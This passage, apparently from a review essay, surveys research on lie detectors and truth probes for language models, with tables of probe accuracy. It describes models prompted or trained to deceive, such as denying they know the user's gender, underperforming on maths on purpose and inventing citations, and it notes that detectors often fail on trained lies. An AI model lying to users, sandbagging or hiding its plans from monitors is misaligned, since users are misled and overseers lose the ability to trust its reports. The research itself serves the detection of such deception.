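Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. They define a lie relative to the "default belief" of the ordinary assistant. To identify that belief, they asked the assistant each question five times, and they kept only the questions it answered correctly. They chose this definition because a falsehood can mislead users whether or not it fits the model's role.

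The test had two versions. In the first, the true answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt and the false ones followed the persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. In the second, both answers followed the persona's prompt, so the true answer was out of character and less likely than the false one given the prompt.

They also built three tests of what else the probes might be detecting:

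- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes the next false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but lets the reply agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** the prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it.

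The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where .5 is guessing and 0 is an exactly reversed ranking. The first eight rows are existing probes and the ninth is an adapted version of one of them.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | .63 | .61 | .98 | .62 | .07 |
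| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | .92 | .82 | .59 | 1.00 | .07 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | .86 | .44 | .40 | .75 | .17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | .94 | .82 | .72 | .64 | .39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | .90 | .33 | 1.00 | .99 | .14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | .91 | .90 | .64 | 1.00 | .03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | .55 | .33 | .79 | 1.00 | .05 |
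| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | .20 | .66 | .64 | .00 | .96 |
| Plain statements in chat format | .90 | .89 | 1.00 | .79 | .11 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' data | .98 | .98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both the correct and the false answers followed the persona's prompt, three existing probes scored below .5, which means they tended to rate the conspiracy theorist's false answers as more truthful than the correct ones. The probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" fell from .90 to .33, so most of its apparent success had probably come from the difference between the prompts.

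The test with Nora is evidence against the idea that these three probes read the persona's beliefs. All three usually ranked the correct answer above the one she believed, and two did so almost perfectly. But they did badly on compliance, so they may have rated the conspiracy theorist's answer as true because the prompt called for it.

Compliance cannot be the whole explanation either. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had one of the worst compliance scores, .03, but still scored .90 on the personas. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three extra tests almost perfectly but scored only .17 on the personas. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find. Alternatively, playing a character may change the hidden states more than reading a sentence about Nora's opinion does.

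Their own probe is trained on plain facts, negated facts, and questions that follow an instruction about how to answer. For instance, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is still labeled "honest" in training, although it disobeys the instruction and the model gives it a probability below 1%. The probe therefore cannot succeed on these examples by detecting obedience or likelihood. It scored at least .90 on the personas for all three models tested.

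This is a real improvement, and the persona results are better evidence for it than the perfect scores on the extra tests, because the training data were designed to help the probe pass those tests. But the researchers discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so its default belief matched the facts on all the remaining questions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the probe tracks the assistant's beliefs or what people label as true. It also cannot show that the conspiracy theorist lied, because whose belief counted was already part of the definition of lying.

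### Readings that change with the context

A probe's reading can change before the model says anything false. Schouten and colleagues tested this with short arguments, such as a premise that December falls in New York's winter and a conclusion about when New York has its shortest days. One of their probes, trained on conclusions without premises, gave an average reading of .50 when a conclusion appeared alone. The average rose to .78 after a supporting premise and fell to .24 after a contradicting one, as we would hope.

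The readings also changed when they should not have. For the same probe, replacing the premise with random characters moved the reading about as far, on average, as the relevant premise had, and an unrelated premise moved it about 90% as far. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters. If random characters can change the reading this much, a contradiction between the reading and the output may have nothing to do with what the model believes.

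Schouten and colleagues also found evidence that the directions play a part in inference. When they moved a premise's hidden state towards falsehood, the readings for conclusions the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. We would expect this effect if the directions worked as beliefs, though accepting the premise without believing it could also produce the effect. They leave open whose beliefs the readings represent.

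Conversations can have a stronger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that telling Gemma 3 27B it was "opposite day" reversed a probe's readings. So they trained a new probe on examples with and without this instruction, a remedy much like von Klinski and colleagues'. The new probe's readings still reversed over some conversations.

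The researchers replayed to the model a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The model's accuracy on related questions fell from 78% to 0%, and the probe began to score the false answers above the true ones. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and the probe's scores changed little. A researcher who compared the probe with the output on chakras would see them agree and might conclude that the model was being honest.

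When two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side being argued. They changed far less after replayed conversations in which a user asked for a science-fiction story and the chatbot wrote one. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs. The consciousness questions are a poor test of truth because people dispute whether "no" is the right answer, but the readings also reversed in the chakra conversation, where the questions were less disputed.

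*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found much more stable probe readings with historical figures. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a figure such as Darwin made it speak convincingly in character. But readings for false claims accepted in the figure's time rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended these claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims accepted in the same period.

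After this training, the average reading for the false claims was .43, close to the middle of the scale, because the probe already scored them as fairly plausible before the model took on a role. The small change suggests that role-play did not make the model accept the claims, but a reading near the middle does not show that the model confidently rejected them.

Deeper training had larger effects. Training a model on a character's outlook and self-descriptions raised the readings by .12, and the model defended the false claims 62% of the time. Another group of models had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice. In the Llama version, readings for falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by .28.

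### One believer, several or none

The stable readings suggest that a model may keep one set of beliefs across its roles, like an actor who plays Macbeth without believing he is king of Scotland. When such a model plays a conspiracy theorist, its words would contradict its beliefs. That would be pretence if the user knew about the role, but it could be a lie if the user didn't. The larger changes after deeper training are compatible with this view, because training may change the beliefs themselves.

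Alternatively, each persona may have its own beliefs. The reversals during conversations fit this view, though they could also come from a probe that detects which answer the context calls for. If the conspiracy theorist is the speaker and believes that the Moon landing was staged, his answer is sincere. A probe for the ordinary assistant's beliefs would give a result that conflicts with his answer because it measures a different persona's beliefs.

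The choice between these views can change whether an answer counts as a lie. If Nora is the speaker and really believes that 7 × 6 is 13, then by subjectivist standards she can lie by saying 42. Von Klinski and colleagues would count 42 as honest and 13 as a lie, because they compare both answers with what the ordinary assistant says.

A third possibility is that neither the model nor its personas believe anything, and the hidden states change to suit whatever text the model is continuing. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards describing the changes as role-play without belief. They point out that the probe readings changed in much the same way whether the model had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had replayed someone else's. If there is no belief, a false answer may still mislead a user, but it isn't a lie, even if it contradicts the probe.

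The swings during an argument do not establish this third view. If the probe detects what Friedman and Duede call acceptance, its readings could swing with the side being argued while a single believer's beliefs stayed the same.

A probe reading that stays the same across personas would not establish what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues' training examples rewarded their probe for giving the same verdict when an instruction called for the opposite answer, so the probe unsurprisingly found something stable across personas. That could be the model's own belief or a representation of what most informed people think.

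## Checking what a model believes without relying on the probe

To score a probe as a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies. A false statement is a lie only if the model believed the opposite. Researchers cannot use the probe they are testing to find out what the model believed, so they need another method.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) points out a circularity in testing lie detectors. Anyone who can show that a model believes the opposite of what it said has already detected the lie, so researchers can test a detector only on lies that some other method can catch. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and researchers can confirm the belief behind 60 of them. If a probe catches 57 of those 60, its measured success rate is 95%, but its success rate on all 100 could be anything from 57% to 97%. The other 40 may well be harder for the probe to catch, since lies that one method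 can detect may also be easier for other methods.

Testing a probe against independent checks is still worthwhile because the checks rest on different assumptions about belief. A probe whose results matched several checks would have better support than one whose results matched only one.

### Asking again without the pressure

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* is built on this idea. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as a benchmark of over 1,500 examples that elicits a model's beliefs, pressures the model to say something else, and looks for contradictions. The pressure may be a role with a motive to lie, a request for disinformation, or a half-written draft that contains a falsehood.

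The benchmark compares a model's statements with its beliefs rather than with the facts, so it can measure honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness readily lied under pressure.

The method assumes that the model answers sincerely without pressure and keeps the same belief under pressure. One of the benchmark's six categories has no belief questions. In that category, the system prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story, and the model is counted as believing the facts because the prompt states them.

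In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda question whether answers that a benchmark labels dishonest are actually deceptive. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and unwavering stare. The benchmark would count this reply as dishonest, though the model may only have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly judged them unlikely. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking may itself have raised this suspicion.

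Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, counted a reply as a lie if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. They applied this rule to four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using about 450 of Azaria and Mitchell's statements for each. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest replies from models with public weights.

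The rule excludes wrong answers that come from ignorance. But the model normally gets every statement right, as in von Klinski and colleagues' persona test, so the results cannot show whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or the facts. A probe could also succeed by detecting the instruction to deceive. Goyal and colleagues did not give their probes the system prompt, but they suspect that the hidden states partly reflected it. Even a classifier that read only the question and the reply reached an AUROC between .78 and .91, depending on the model.

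Their results on other kinds of lie support this suspicion. With the most data and access, the probes averaged .99 on the instructed lies but only .67 on three kinds they had not seen in training:

- denying knowledge of an answer to a user who had stated a harmful purpose,
- giving such a user a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions,
- and claiming the opposite of the model's established description of itself.

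On the second kind, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored .49, no better than guessing. A probe that had learned to detect when a reply contradicts a belief should have done better, if the labels were right. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they fitted the original kind more closely.

### Why clear examples are scarce

Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They think researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector for it, partly because misleading behaviour may be role-play or only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may be trying to fool its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing whether the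 dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be producing a learned response, without any view about what Alice will believe.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. By contrast, after prompts from the MASK benchmark, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. The effect also didn't last when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was sincere, even though it contradicted what the model would say without the prompt.

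Beliefs that come from a prompt can be less firm. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than putting the facts in an ordinary model's prompt, but the trained model still gave up the beliefs when a user kept disputing them.

Looking for lies instead of strategic deception would not help much. Lies are easier to produce because they require no plan to mislead anyone, but researchers still have to know what the model believes. Asking it the same question in different words is often enough if it is being honest, but a model that is keeping up a lie may answer falsely every time. Researchers then have to rely on what it says in other contexts, where its beliefs may be different.

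### Predicting what the model does

For these reasons, Smith and colleagues prefer to infer beliefs from behaviour. As a working definition, they follow Dennett in attributing a belief to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so we can often work out one of the three from the other two. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

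Smolin and Wilder turn the definition into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a hidden-role game was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, they used 16 separate prompts, each asking for either a probability estimate or a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

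Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

P(yes) = σ(α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))),

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe, and α and β are numbers fitted separately for each prompt. Suppose α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the decision to test a patient. A model with a degree of belief of .25 that the patient has the disease will recommend the test about half the time. At .5 it will do so about 90% of the time, and at .1 about 10% of the time.

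They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The best models were also good at reporting z. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

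Unlike neutral questioning on known facts, this check does not use the correct answers to infer what a model believes, so it can identify false beliefs. Researchers could collect false claims for which z is high, then see whether a truth probe agrees with z or with the facts.

However, nobody gave these models a reason to mislead. If a model told the same lie in all 16 answers, z would represent what it was pretending to believe. What a model believes in one conversation is also an imperfect guide to what it believes in another. In a further test with two of the models, copies of the same model reasoned separately about the same case and then stated a probability. About half of the variation in their answers came from differences in their reasoning.

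In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs it acts on. They asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to answer yes or no to the diagnosis or defer. They used four medical datasets and four model versions, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

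The main test compares patients for whom a model stated the same probability. Imagine 100 patients for whom it said 30%, of whom 30 have the disease. If the model acts on that probability alone, it should diagnose the disease about as often in the 30 who have it as in the 70 who don't. If it diagnoses 25 of the 30 and only five of the 70, its decisions must have used information that its stated probability did not reflect.

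All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the strict version of this test, though often not by much. Adding a patient's true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% in some combinations and by about 23% in the worst. Some of this improvement could have come from details in the prompt that affected the decision for other reasons. But when Yamin and colleagues accounted for those details, 12 of the 16 combinations still showed a significant improvement.

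A large failure means that the model was probably acting on more than the probability it stated. It does not show that the model lied, since the model may be bad at expressing its belief as a number. Passing does not show that the number is a belief either, because a system that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would also pass, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

### Beliefs implanted by training

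Researchers can try to give a model a belief instead of trying to discover what it already believes. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate news articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if a false claim were true, then train the model on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 documents per fact in the standard version of this method.

Implanting false beliefs in a model could help show whether a truth probe tracks what the model believes or what is true, because the two then differ. Suppose researchers train a model on documents saying that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1937. A probe trained on ordinary facts has followed the implanted belief if it now classifies "The bridge opened in 1932" as true, and the real date if it classifies the statement as false.

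The second result would be harder to interpret. The probe may track truth or common opinion rather than the model's belief, or the training may have changed only what the model says. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to check whether a model holds an implanted belief in much the same way as they would check any other belief, so they still face the original problem of how to tell what a model believes.

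They cite *Believe It or Not* (2025), by Slocum and colleagues, as a good example of such checking. It found that the training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially when the claim is implausible. The quality of the documents does not obviously explain these failures. The original Llama model rated documents on many of the subjects as probably machine-written, but its beliefs still changed when the researchers trained it on them.

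Models adopt some implanted false claims more fully than others, so a test that compares many of them would be more informative. A probe that detects belief should classify a claim as true when the model relies on it in other tasks and defends it under challenge. It should be more likely to classify a claim as false when the model abandons it at the first objection. A probe that tracks the facts would classify both kinds of claim as false.

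Researchers who have successfully implanted a false belief in a model could also instruct it to lie about that belief. A model that believes the bridge opened in 1932 might lie by giving the true year, 1937, which would test whether a detector responds to the model's belief or to the facts. Smith and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it avoids the difficulties with role-play and context.

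### Models trained to hide what they believe

Researchers who want lies that do not depend on an instruction in the prompt often use a model organism, which is a model they have trained to behave deceptively. Cooney and colleagues argue that many of these models may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe the sky is blue, but it might also now believe the sky is green, or produce the sentence as a reflex without any belief about the sky's color.

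A survey of seven families of publicly available model organisms found that the developers of three had checked only that the model showed the intended behaviour. Others came with some evidence of belief, but it could be explained differently. In one family, called Taboo, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word does not appear in the training data, which suggests that the model has worked it out. But the model could have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

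The underlying models may be part of the problem. Many of the families use Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Before any special training, it made false confessions by answering yes to four of 22 questions, for example claiming to have a hidden objective. If a model confesses to things it has not learned to do, its confessions and denials are poor evidence of what it believes.

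Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models from two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning before they reply. Between them they have seven hidden behaviours, all but one of which appear in both versions. Some models invent academic citations when asked about AI safety, and others deliberately do badly at maths questions in English. Two of the behaviours are secret beliefs, one that the user is female and one that the user is male.

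To train them, the researchers first wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and recorded the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions. After another model made small corrections to these responses, they removed the system prompt and trained the Qwen model on the corrected versions, including the reasoning. When someone asks one of the resulting models about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer and should deny knowing it, then replies that it has no information.

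They checked for the belief in two ways. They discarded responses in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of it, and they tested the gender and maths models on new tasks where the belief would matter without being mentioned. For example, the French translation of "I went to the bakery" needs a different form of the verb if the speaker is a woman. The gender models used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. We should not expect 100%, because a model can answer many of these tasks well without using the belief.

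An earlier female version of the gender model, made by other researchers, assumed that the user was male in 23% of tasks of the same kind. A male version from Liars' Bench assumed the trained gender only 49% of the time. The new models are therefore better evidence of a belief that applies beyond the training questions.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors. Three were classifiers:

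- **Apollo:** a probe that reads hidden states from the reply, trained on facts that follow honest or deceptive instructions.
- **Did-You-Lie:** a probe that reads the hidden state when the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it has just lied.
- **Unrelated Questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.

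The fourth detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and its reply but not the system prompt.

The researchers first tested the four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. All the detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations from .41 to .71. This is encouraging, but the labels again depend on neutral questioning, and some of the role-play prompts may have changed what a model believed, so the researchers treat this test mainly as a way to compare detectors.

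The next table compares the classifiers on prompted lies and on lies from the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest, so guessing gives .5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | .85 | .52 | .91 | .75 |
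| Did-You-Lie | .81 | .65 | .87 | .75 |
| Unrelated Questions | .85 | .50 | .93 | .62 |

The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of .82.

Part of the drop for Apollo's probe comes from the cut-off between "lie" and "honest". Its AUROC was still .75, but its balanced accuracy was barely above guessing. The researchers had set the cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies to everyday requests. A different cut-off might do better on the trained models, but choosing it would require labelled examples, as with Azaria and Mitchell's probe.

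Training doesn't explain the whole drop. When the researchers used a system prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model hide the user's gender, Apollo and Unrelated Questions already performed close to chance, so they seem to have trouble with this sort of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of .85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained gender models probably comes from the training.

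Cooney and colleagues think such detectors may still be useful alongside other evidence. But even on prompted lies, the best of the three classifiers reached only .91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested. If that meant catching 91% of lies and clearing 91% of honest replies, then among 1,000 replies with ten lies, the classifier would catch about nine lies and wrongly flag about 89 honest replies.

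Liars' Bench had already reported that existing detectors performed close to chance in many settings. In both studies, a detector's success on one kind of lie does not reliably predict its success on others, but the studies define lying somewhat differently. Liars' Bench counts a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context, whereas Cooney and colleagues require it to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. Since a prompt can change a model's belief, Cooney and colleagues' definition is closer to the belief condition.

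Cooney and colleagues also found problems with the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, in which models give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with potentially dangerous applications. A separate model they used as a checker disagreed with the official answer for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. They are unsure how much this affects the results.

A label can be right even when the official answer is wrong, because a model can believe a wrong answer. If it consistently gives the official answer under neutral questioning and then switches when the user mentions a harmful purpose, it may still be lying. But the higher rate of disagreement among the supposed lies is worrying, because in some of these cases the model may have had no settled view and given the official answer by luck, or it may have switched to an answer it found more plausible.

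Smith and colleagues found another problem with an earlier version of these questions, which told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to thwart the user's plan. It probably didn't intend to deceive the user, since it disclosed what it was doing.

### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its reply because current models often need to reason in writing to carry out a complicated plan. If a model writes that the user must not find out about a mistake and then denies the mistake, the reasoning helps explain the denial. Smith and colleagues accept that labels based on such explicit statements are generally sound for current models.

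One objection to relying on written reasoning alone is that any deception the model does not write down would be labelled honest. A detector tested on those labels might also have learned to recognise written plans to deceive, and nobody could tell whether it would work without such plans. These problems will matter more if future models can plan without writing, or can hide their plans in innocent-looking text.

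The judge's accuracy depends heavily on what a model writes. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was .95 for Qwen 3.6 27B but only .53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out reasoning before it replies. Its score of .82 on the trained models is also inflated, because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning did not show the belief, which gave the judge an advantage the other detectors did not have.

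The 13 trained models present another difficulty. The system prompt used to create the gender models' training data told the model to reason explicitly that it knew the user's gender and then to deny knowing it. Training therefore rewarded both the private statement and the public denial. Like the denial, the sentence "I do know the user is female" could be a learned response, so it is weak evidence of belief by itself.

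The French translations are better evidence because the model uses the same information in a task that isn't about it. This comes close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. But a model could treat every user as female for the purpose of replying without believing that they are, as Friedman and Duede's barrister accepts that her client is innocent without believing it. One test would be to have the user mention being someone's husband or father. If the model believes that the user is female, this should at least weaken the belief and change its later translations.
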